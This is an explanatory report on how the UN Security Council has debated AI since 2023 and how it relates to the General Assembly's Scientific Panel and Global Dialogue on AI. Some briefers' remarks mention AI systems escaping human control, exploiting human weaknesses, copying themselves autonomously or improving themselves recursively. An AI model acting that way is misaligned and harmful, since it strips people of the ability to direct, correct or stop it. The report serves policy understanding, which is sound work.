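# The UN Security Council's debates on AI and the UN Scientific Panel on AI

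## What the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Scientific Panel each do

The United Nations Security Council (the Council), the 15-member organ responsible for international peace and security, has met repeatedly to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2023. Over the same period, the UN General Assembly (the Assembly), in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the UN's two standing bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for all member states. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and other parties on AI policy.

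The Council can take decisions that every member state must carry out, but it has no body that works on AI. The Assembly has two, but on matters of peace and security it can only discuss and recommend. Article 29 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs, just as Article 22 does for the Assembly, so the obstacle to a Council body on AI is political rather than legal. According to *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 analysis from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, a dedicated Council body or agenda item would take more agreement among the five permanent members than currently exists, and the Council has no systematic way to draw on the new scientific bodies.

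### The Council's powers

In the UN Charter, member states gave the Security Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security (Article 24) and agreed to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger the peace. Under Article 39, it may find that aggression or a breach of the peace has occurred, or that a situation amounts to a "threat to the peace". After such a finding, it may impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as breaking off trade, communications or diplomatic relations, and may take military action under Article 42 if those measures have failed or would fail.

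The Security Council's substantive decisions need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto one by voting against it. The Charter calls for their "concurring votes", but Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York, explains in *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) that in practice an abstention counts as concurring. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them.

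None of these articles depends on a particular technology. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) calls the Charter "technology-neutral" because its main provisions concern effects, not the means that produce them. The International Court of Justice likewise held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council has also applied the idea of a threat well beyond armed conflict. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it used the milder wording "likely to endanger" for COVID-19.

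An AI-enabled attack that shut down a country's power grid could therefore come before the Council, and so could a less dramatic development if enough members thought it dangerous. The judgement is more political than legal, so members have considerable discretion. The enforcement articles are harder to apply to AI. Article 41 lists communications that states may interrupt, ending with "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. Article 42 refers to air, sea and land forces, so an enforcement operation by cyber means would need a looser reading. Nobody has yet worked out in detail when AI would amount to a threat to the peace, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation counts this among five practical gaps in the Council's handling of AI.

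### How AI reaches the Council's table

The Council has no agenda item on AI and receives no regular reports on it, so it discusses AI when a member raises the subject. That member is usually the Council's president. The presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order, and the president normally adds one or two events of its choice to the month's programme after consulting the other members. Other members can request a meeting or organise an informal one.

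A meeting's format determines who may speak and whether the meeting can result in a decision. The table lists formal meetings first and draws on the handbook and the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which sets out the Council's current working methods.

| Format | Who may speak | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Council members, other states at their request, and sometimes briefers | Formal and public, with a verbatim record |
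| Debate | Council members, states with a direct or special interest, and sometimes briefers | Formal and public, with a verbatim record |
| Briefing | Invited briefers, then Council members | Formal and public, with a verbatim record |
| Private meeting | Council members and those they invite | Formal but closed |
| Consultations of the whole | Council members and UN officials | Informal and closed, with no record |
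| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and invited outsiders, with the president in the chair | Informal and closed |
| Arria-formula meeting | Anyone the organising members invite | Informal, open or closed, with no written record |

The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 invited colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest because no existing format would let the priest brief them privately. These meetings are convenient for contested subjects because they do not need the agreement of the full Council and members may stay away. Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings devoted to technology from late 2016 to 2025, nearly two-thirds of them in this format, and attributes the preference partly to political sensitivities.

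An Arria-formula meeting cannot produce a Council decision. At a formal meeting, the Council may adopt a resolution by vote or issue a presidential statement. A presidential statement needs the consent of all 15 members and is weaker than a resolution. Members can also agree unanimously on a press statement, but it is not a Council decision.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. In September 2024, member states had decided in principle to create them, as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a UN body for AI to the Security Council in 2023.

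The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call, selects 40 candidates for expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender, and recommends them to the Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so while serving. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. UN staff support must come from existing resources. For other funding, the Panel relies on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, which the UN must make public.

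The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. The resolution does not define "non-prescriptive". On an ordinary reading, the Panel may set out what a safeguard achieves, or what happens without one, but may not tell governments to adopt it. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs brief the Assembly's plenary in an interactive session up to twice a year. One such session took place on 19 June 2026 (EU, 2026).

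The consensus of August 2025 did not extend to the appointments. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of experts. He had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN record of the meeting. The other 72 member states did not vote.

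The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to its core missions, the first of which was international peace and security, the Council's area of responsibility. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to Russian state institutions. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Russia and China voted in favour, along with American allies in Europe and Asia. The permanent members were therefore split over the Panel before it had published anything. The Panel still includes Americans, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominees from the United States.

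The Scientific Panel's 40 members took office on 12 February 2026, and their terms end on 11 February 2029. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, always alongside another UN event. The Assembly scheduled the 2026 session alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva and the 2027 session alongside a forum on science and technology in New York. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The two co-chairs summarize each session. The 2027 co-chairs will also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.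 These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### The limit to the non-military domain

The preamble to resolution 79/325 limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain" and adds that these "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". For the Council, this is the most important part of the resolution.

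States tightened this language as they negotiated. An early UN General Assembly draft, from June 2025, used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The 24 June draft applied the limit loosely to the resolution itself, saying that it "focuses on" AI outside the military. The 17 July draft extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the final text kept that version. The limit appears only in the preamble and in none of the twelve numbered paragraphs, but the drafting history makes it hard to treat as an oversight.

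The Assembly deals with military AI separately, under resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The resolution is premised on international law, including the Charter and the law of armed conflict, applying throughout the life cycle of military AI. The Secretary-General reported on the subject in June 2025. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, specific attention to military AI has grown since 2023 in the Assembly, in the Council and at a series of summits on responsible military use. Unlike the Panel, the Council may take up AI in targeting, autonomous weapons and command systems, which are probably the uses closest to its daily work, but it cannot turn to the Panel for an assessment of them.

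Many dangers fall on both sides of the line between military and non-military AI, because the line depends on purpose and the same system can serve several purposes. Criminals who use a commercial model to break into a hospital's network are outside the military domain, while an army that uses the same model against an enemy's power grid is inside it. Similarly, a system that speeds up vaccine research may also help a state or a terrorist group obtain what it needs for a biological weapon. Security Council Report, using the Secretary-General's report on military AI as a main source, lists cyberattacks, synthetic disinformation and easier access to biological weapons among the risks of AI. People with no connection to any armed force could exploit all three. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, could begin in an ordinary company and still become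 a matter of international security.

Resolution 79/325 defines neither "non-military domain" nor "military purposes", so the Panel has to decide for itself where the boundary lies. A workable reading would let it assess how much a civilian model helps someone attack a network or build a pathogen, but not how armed forces might use that help. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) includes security in one of its seven fields of findings, "Security, systems and environmental implications", and has the heading "Scope of mandate" in its closing chapter on gaps and next steps.

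### How a Panel finding could reach the Council

Suppose the Panel reports in a thematic brief that widely available AI systems now let people with little training disable hospital networks. The subject is civilian, so it falls within the Panel's mandate. The Panel presents the work at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs discuss it with the Assembly. All 15 Council members sit in the Assembly and will know of the finding, but the Council will not have formally received it.

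The quickest way for the Panel to brief the Council would be for a sympathetic Council president to schedule a briefing on AI and propose a Panel member as speaker. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure says the Council "may invite" UN officials, or anyone else it "considers competent for the purpose", to inform its members. An opponent could force a procedural vote, in which no permanent member could veto the invitation but its supporters would need nine votes. In March 2018, supporters of a briefing on Syria by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights fell short in a vote of this kind, and members quickly organised an Arria-formula meeting instead. Members could do the same for the Panel.

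The speaker could describe the evidence on hospital attacks to the Council. If an ambassador asked whether the Council should impose sanctions on a state that shelters the attackers, any advice would be the speaker's own, because the Panel's reports may not prescribe policy and its members serve as individuals. The resolution also does not specify who may speak for the Panel outside the Assembly and the Dialogue.

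Other routes put more pressure on the president. Under rule 3, the president "shall call a meeting" when a state brings a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, when the Assembly draws attention to a dangerous situation under Article 11, or when the Secretary-General raises a matter under Article 99. Article 99 suits a scientific finding best because it covers "any matter" that in the Secretary-General's opinion may threaten peace and security, while a general trend in technology is hard to present as a dispute or a situation. Despite the wording of rule 3, Security Council Report notes that presidents sometimes decline to call a meeting when members disagree about holding it. Even if a meeting took place, the Council would not have to hear from the Panel.

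None of resolution 79/325, the Charter, the provisional rules or the 2024 note on working methods contains such an obligation. The resolution does not mention the Security Council. The closest it comes is a paragraph that encourages UN bodies to take the Panel's contributions into consideration, and that paragraph is about helping countries build up their AI capacity. A co-chair of the Panel briefed Council members by invitation in 2026.

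The Council has firmer arrangements with the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on countries emerging from conflict. In the 2024 note, Council members stated their intention to "regularly request, deliberate and draw upon" the Commission's advice and to invite its chair to public meetings where appropriate. The Council issued that note eight months before the Panel existed. Its members could add a similar paragraph on the Panel without amending the Charter or asking the Assembly, but they adopt such notes by consensus, so the United States, which voted against the Panel's appointment, would have to agree.

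## The first Council meetings on AI, 2023 and 2024

On 18 July 2023, the United Kingdom, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by two outside briefers invited under rule 39: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All 15 Council members then spoke. According to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), the meeting lasted just over two hours and ended without a decision.

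### The briefings by Clark and Zeng

Clark argued that governments could not leave AI development solely to companies. About ten years earlier, the British company DeepMind had shown how to teach an AI system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023, Clark said, developers were using the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors and designed parts of semiconductors. Companies had the computers, data and capital for this work, so they would probably keep deciding how the technology developed.

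Clark warned that AI systems could be misused and were unpredictable, and he thought both dangers were worse because so few firms were building the systems. Useful abilities come with harmful ones, so a system that helps researchers understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also do not understand how their systems work, which Clark compared to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Users therefore find applications that nobody foresaw, some of them harmful, and a system may show subtle faults only after its release.

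To explain why this was a political problem, Clark described AI as a kind of labour that companies sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He said that anyone with enough money and data could now create an artificial expert in a given field. He argued that a company selling such labour to the whole world gains political influence, and that governments have to decide who may use these experts and which kinds companies may create.

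Clark proposed that AI go through rigorous evaluation, as people do in critical jobs from the emergency services to the military. But in July 2023 there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems (the most capable models of the time) for discrimination, misuse or safety. Companies therefore knew more about their products than governments did, and governments struggled to hold them to account. Clark advised states to first develop ways to measure a given capability or flaw, and predicted that "grand policy ideas" would fail without such measurement. States that did not invest in evaluation risked regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to bind them.

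Clark spoke as an executive of a company that such tests would cover and that might gain if governments adopted leading developers' methods. The Council could not easily act on the advice because it has no means of testing a model. Clark's examples of good practice all came from outside the Council: the European Union's AI framework, China's rules on generative AI, American risk guidelines and a planned British summit on AI safety.

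Zeng was more concerned with what people might let AI decide. He thought the systems of 2023 processed information without understanding it, so nobody could trust them as responsible agents. He wanted humans to keep control of all AI-enabled weapons and to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons. He also opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries, because it might exploit human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because nobody had yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses or given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. He said that finding such a reason might take decades.

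Zeng also proposed a Council working group on AI for peace and security, the one proposal that the Council could have carried out by itself. He argued that experts would find it easier to agree on scientific and technical questions and could then help members with their decisions. In March 2026, Security Council Report found that the Council still lacked a mechanism with this kind of expertise. It recommended an informal expert group on technology, which a few interested members could start without a Council decision.

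### The UN body that Guterres backed

At the meeting, Guterres supported a new UN entity for AI. It would help countries gain the benefits of the technology, reduce the risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments, which often lacked it. He named three existing bodies as models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023) joins the three with "or", but the verbatim record has "and", so it is unclear whether he wanted one body to combine their very different functions or was offering a choice between them.

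| Model | Main function | UN counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites to verify that states do not divert material to weapons | None |
| ICAO | Adopts safety and technical standards for civil aviation, which states apply through national law | None with comparable authority |
| IPCC | Assesses published research on climate change for governments | The Panel, for non-military AI |

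The IPCC is the only body that the Panel resembles. Both review existing research and avoid prescribing policy. However, the IPCC's members are governments, whose delegates approve its main summaries line by line, while the Panel's experts serve as individuals. No UN body has the power to inspect AI developers, so none can enter a data centre, examine a model or check a company's safety tests. UN agencies such as UNESCO issue recommendations on AI, but states may ignore them, and the Dialogue can discuss safety standards without adopting any.

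The testing Clark called for developed mainly outside the UN. In November 2024, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose researchers work on shared benchmarks for evaluating AI systems.

The missing inspection function is especially important for the Council. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report to the Security Council any state that breaks its safeguards obligations. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. An AI agency built on this model could have had a duty to report its findings to the Council, whereas the Panel depends on an invitation.

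In the same speech, Guterres gave reasons why AI would be harder to govern than nuclear technology. Powerful models were already available to the public, companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies, and AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace". A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, so it is harder for inspectors to track than uranium they can weigh or centrifuges they can count. These difficulties do not rule out inspection, since the large data centres that train frontier models are easier to find than the models themselves, but they make the IAEA an imperfect guide to governing AI.

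### How Council members responded

None of the 15 members explicitly endorsed the new entity. The United States did not comment on it. Its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed further Council discussions, including on "when and how to take action" if governments or others misused AI to undermine peace and security. He also promoted existing US initiatives: voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks and a proposed political declaration on responsible military use, which he encouraged all states to endorse.

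China said many of Guterres's proposals deserved study and supported a central coordinating role for the UN. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts. China also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. It accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development.

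Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the British concept note contained no concrete argument for a link between AI and international security, and that assessing the risks would require years of expert discussion in specialised forums. He had put the question to an AI system and read out the reply, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. He said the reply supported Russia's view that the link was "somewhat artificial", although the threats it listed were examples of such a link. Russia also opposed "supranational oversight bodies" for AI, a position that would rule out a body like the IAEA.

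Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, opened his speech with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and then pointed out that it contained "conceptual imprecisions". He argued that developers had built AI mostly for civilian purposes, so its largest effects on society would probably come from peaceful uses, and it was premature to treat it mainly as a security issue. He said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents but should take care "not to overly securitize the topic" (treat it chiefly as a threat) by concentrating discussion in its own chamber. Brazil considered the General Assembly the best forum for long-term discussion because every state belongs to it.

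Brazil nevertheless called for a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, and noted with alarm reports that AI-assisted systems could design poisonous compounds within hours. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership to develop the principles for AI. States followed this preference for the General Assembly when they created the Panel and the Dialogue, but they limited both bodies to non-military AI, which left the military uses that worried Brazil to other forums.

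In July 2023, Mozambique said that states should negotiate a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. A scientific body might help to assess such evidence, but no UN body then had the task of doing so for all governments.

### From the proposal to the Panel

Guterres told the Council that, as a first step, he was convening an advisory board on AI, which would report on options for global governance by the end of 2023. The board, named the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, began work that October, published an interim report in December and completed its final report in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on AI standards, a network to build skills in developing countries, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not propose an inspection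 agency, but said states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious.

On 22 September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement on international cooperation, at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, committed states to the Panel and the Dialogue. The advisory body had recommended creating a global fund, but states only asked for options for financing AI capacity in developing countries. The advisory body's final report appeared only days before the summit, so the body probably influenced the Compact mainly through its interim report and its consultations with governments.

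The Council meeting publicized this plan but probably did not cause it. Guterres had told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and had announced plans for an advisory body. At the Council meeting on 18 July, he said that he was already convening the board and that some member states had already raised the idea of the new entity. Work on the Compact was also under way, and France mentioned its own contribution to it. The United Arab Emirates traced the effort back further, to a proposal it had made with Switzerland five years earlier, which had led Guterres to set up a panel on digital cooperation.

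The Council took no decision on the proposal, and states negotiated the Compact through the Assembly. When Guterres recounted the history to the Council in December 2024, he credited the advisory body's global consultations and the leaders at the summit. The July meeting may have drawn ministers' attention to the idea sooner, but there is no sign that the Panel depended on it. The meeting did show early on which designs states would resist. Russia rejected international oversight and Brazil favoured the Assembly, and the eventual Panel belongs to the Assembly and has no oversight role.

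### The presidential statement of October 2024

The Council continued to discuss technology, often informally. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI's impact on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, which both countries had raised in July. Switzerland held another in May 2024 on using science for peace and security, and returned to the subject in October, when it held the Council presidency.

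On 21 October 2024, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired a briefing called "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". Its main example was neurotechnology, which connects devices to the brain or nervous system. Security Council Report's *November 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) lists the speakers as the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, two Swiss specialists in neurotechnology and the head of a Geneva centre on security policy. AI was one part of a wider discussion. The United Nations (2024) reported that the experts urged the Council to keep up with developments including quantum technology and artificial general intelligence.

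The same day, at a separate meeting, the Council issued a presidential statement, its only text up to March 2026 on technology as a subject in its own right. The recording of the meeting in the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024) lasts just over two minutes. In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), members recognised that the convergence of scientific fields might bring an "unprecedented acceleration in capabilities", with benefits and risks for peace and security. They committed the Council to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", but only "where appropriate", in line with its mandate and as far as the advances affect international peace and security. The statement takes note of the Assembly's work on science and new technologies, but it does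 not mention AI or the Panel, which states had agreed to a month earlier.

Early drafts would have given the commitment more practical effect. According to Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024), Switzerland circulated its first version on 4 October. Members negotiated at one meeting and then by email, under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Members objected three times before it passed on 21 October.

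A paragraph in the first draft invited the Secretary-General to brief the Council every year on scientific advances and to consider them in conflict prevention, conflict analysis and mission planning. It also suggested that he cover them in his reports on situations before the Council. Negotiators removed the paragraph at the request of one member, which Security Council Report does not name. They also removed references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientific bodies that could supply the Council with evidence. Despite the briefing's title, they dropped a reference to the need to anticipate the effects of scientific developments as well as take them into account. They also removed references to humanitarian law and human rights law at one member's request, but kept a general reference to international law.

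After these cuts, the Council still promised to consider science but had no agreed process for hearing about it. At an annual briefing, members could have regularly discussed scientific evidence, and after 2025 the Secretary-General could have presented the Panel's yearly findings on civilian AI.

Several members still wanted such an arrangement. On 21 October, Switzerland recommended that the Secretary-General inform the Council regularly, through an annual briefing or his thematic reports. At the same meeting, Mozambique called for regular briefings on scientific advances. Switzerland could press for regular briefings as a member only until its two-year term ended that December.

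### The briefing of December 2024

Security Council Report's preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), noted that a briefing on AI was a signature event of the United States' Council presidency in December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the briefing on 19 December. The outside speakers were Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also sat on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board.

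LeCun was far more optimistic about the risks than Clark and Zeng had been. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he said there was no evidence that existing AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, probably within one or two decades, but to remain under human control because of built-in guardrails. He urged states to support free and open-source models, which anyone can adapt, and not to hinder them with regulation. This recommendation suited Meta's business, since Meta was a leading producer of such models.

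Li focused more on public investment. She said that a few large companies and countries controlled much of the innovation in AI because training required so much data and computing power. She proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool resources and help set norms for responsible development. She also called for a global research agenda, since nobody yet knew the scale of risks such as disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems.

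Council members had now heard one invited scientist warn that AI could cause human extinction and another say that current systems posed no existential risk. They had no scientific body of their own to compare the evidence behind the two positions. The Panel can do this for civilian AI, although its members may also disagree.

Guterres again discussed the Panel and the Dialogue at this meeting. He described the Compact as the "first universally endorsed framework on AI governance" and said that the new arrangements would give "every country a seat at the table". The Assembly still had to settle how the two bodies would work, and he urged member states to "move swiftly", warning that every moment of delay in establishing international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. Separately, he asked Council members to lead by example and keep competition over new technologies from destabilising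 international peace. He did not ask the Council to receive the Panel's reports or invite the Panel's experts.

Blinken saw a larger role for the Council, saying that its members should help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He compared this to how the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. He praised the Compact's vision but did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue. The next American administration took a very different view of UN work on AI. China called for states to carry out the Compact and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

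Russia accepted a coordinating role for the UN but not for the Council. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit the discussion to 15 states. He said the Summit of the Future had outlined the UN's new arrangements for AI and that "the Security Council is not part of that infrastructure". The Council remained outside those arrangements after the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, although the Compact did not reduce the Council's authority under the Charter.

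## The open debate of September 2025

On 24 September 2025, four weeks after the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the Council's first open debate on AI. It was the Council's third formal meeting on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 60 states from outside the Council also spoke, and South Korea had to suspend the meeting twice before finishing it on 26 September.

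South Korea had already organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI with Greece and France on 4 April. The organisers asked in the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea* what "practical responses" the UN, including the Council, could offer to existing initiatives on the responsible use of AI. Security Council Report later noted that most participating members wanted the Council to continue its work on the subject. Slovenia pointed out that some Council committees already had instructions to review technological threats periodically and look for ways to counter them, and thought the whole Council could do the same.

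Before the September debate, South Korea's ambassador circulated a concept note, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Cha, 2025). He argued that the Council had a "distinct role" wherever the use or misuse of AI affected its responsibilities, such as conflict prevention and peace operations. He added that the Council could draw attention to risks that "might fall outside the scope" of other UN processes. Military AI falls outside the Panel's scope, although the Assembly discusses it elsewhere. Cha cited the Assembly's resolution on military AI, which South Korea had drafted with the Netherlands, but did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue. He did ask how the Council could reinforce existing UN initiatives, so states were free to bring up the two bodies.

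### What the briefers asked for

Of the three briefers, only Guterres mentioned the Panel. He said the Panel and the Dialogue would help "connect science, policy and practice", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. He said he would soon open nominations for the Panel and asked governments to propose eminent experts and provide enough resources for timely assessments. As in December 2024, he did not ask the Council to use the Panel's findings.

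Guterres's main requests to the Council concerned military AI. He wanted humans to control every use of force and make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He called for a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for a dedicated process among states on military AI. He also asked for safeguards against AI-generated deception in conflicts and for money to help developing countries build their AI capacity.

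Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, spoke by video. He said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, but that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. He warned that AI could give a few companies or countries excessive economic, political or military power, and could help malicious users build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He also said that people might irreversibly lose control of advanced systems, and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small.

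Bengio called for more research on safe AI, more government oversight of developers and international "red lines" that no developer may cross. Earlier that week, he and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had publicly supported such limits. He also wanted research into verifying agreements, because countries that distrust each other need to check compliance. Researchers were working on software and hardware for this purpose, which might eventually provide some of the inspection capacity that the UN lacks for AI.

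Bengio drew on the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, for his evidence. More than 100 independent experts were working on it, with a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The report already covered, for advanced AI, some of the work the Assembly wanted the Panel to do for non-military AI, but most UN member states had no part in it. The Panel had no members yet, so the Council had to rely on outside science. Bengio briefed the Council again in 2026.

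Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, focused on who gets to build AI. Developers had made progress mainly by using more data and computing power, so a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models. Choi wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that learn from much less data, as children do, and that work well in languages other than English. She asked governments to fund risky research that markets neglect, share datasets and computing power, and train researchers across borders, none of which requires a Council decision.

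### How large a role for the Council

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace and security. Her proposal would have revived an idea that negotiators had removed from the presidential statement of October 2024. The main argument for regular briefings is that the Council may hear of a danger too late if it discusses AI only when the Council's president chooses the subject. Security Council Report observed in its March 2026 study that a technology's dangers may not become fully visible until it is in wide use, when they are harder to contain.

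Other states wanted new sources of expertise. Somalia asked the Council to support regular assessments of emerging AI threats. Burundi proposed an international expert mechanism on AI risks to peace and security, according to the UN transcript of the second day. Sierra Leone called for a worldwide survey of AI use in military and security settings, because there was little data on what AI does in conflicts. The Panel could contribute to the parts of Somalia's and Burundi's proposals that concern civilian AI, but it could not carry out the core of Sierra Leone's survey, which is military.

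Some states wanted the Council to regulate AI or punish its misuse. Guatemala suggested that it consider red lines against AI that improves itself recursively, copies itself autonomously or helps people create weapons of mass destruction. Lithuania wanted targeted sanctions against those who misuse AI to threaten peace. The Council has long imposed sanctions on individuals and groups, so this would need no new kind of power, but members would have to agree on who was responsible for a given misuse.

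Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a more practical case for a Council role. He warned that an incident involving AI could lead states to misunderstand each other and escalate towards war, and said the Council might have to coordinate the response. This argument is persuasive because preventing such an escalation is already the Council's job, whatever technology causes it, so the argument does not depend on the Council regulating AI.

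France and Sierra Leone wanted the Council to complement other UN work, and Switzerland wanted it to build on other UN processes without duplicating them. France said the Council should add value within its own mandate, in conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. The Council authorises peace operations and imposes sanctions, which the Assembly cannot do for it, and AI already affects both. Guyana said that parties had used AI to evade sanctions and that the Council could use it to detect such violations. Denmark described how AI could process satellite and drone data to monitor ceasefires and alert UN staff to troop movements. Slovenia has also described the Council's role as complementary to the Assembly's, so its call for regular briefings is compatible with the French position.

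Two states linked the Council's work to the Assembly's new bodies. Guyana called the Panel and the Dialogue "good entry points" for the Council to contribute to the use of AI for peace and security. According to the UN transcript of the third day, Canada suggested that the Council's work could inform the focus of both bodies. Canada's idea would help the Panel address questions that matter to the Council, but it could also let 15 states influence the priorities of a body that serves 193. Neither state proposed a procedure for sending the Panel's findings to the Council.

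Brazil, which had warned in 2023 against treating AI too much as a security issue, said the General Assembly remained the right place to make international policy on AI. India also wanted states to settle arms control questions in inclusive forums. Their best argument is about legitimacy, since the Council can bind every state, but non-members can only speak in an open debate and cannot vote.

### The Russian and American objections

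Russia took this argument furthest. Its representative doubted that AI as a general theme fell within the Council's mandate. He also objected to the "unnatural overrepresentation" of Western states on the Council, which Russia thought they could use to impose rules that preserved their technological lead. Russia wanted the Global Mechanism, the Assembly's new permanent forum on the security of information technology, to handle cyberattacks involving AI. It wanted autonomous weapons to stay with a group of governmental experts in Geneva, and thought the UN Disarmament Commission could take up other military questions.

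The point about representation is stronger than the one about the mandate. Russia itself told the Council that an uncontrolled AI race could endanger humanity's future, a danger that is hard to separate from international peace and security. It also argued that Council discussion was premature because the specialised bodies had not yet agreed on basic terms, but this lack of agreement also shows how slowly those bodies work.

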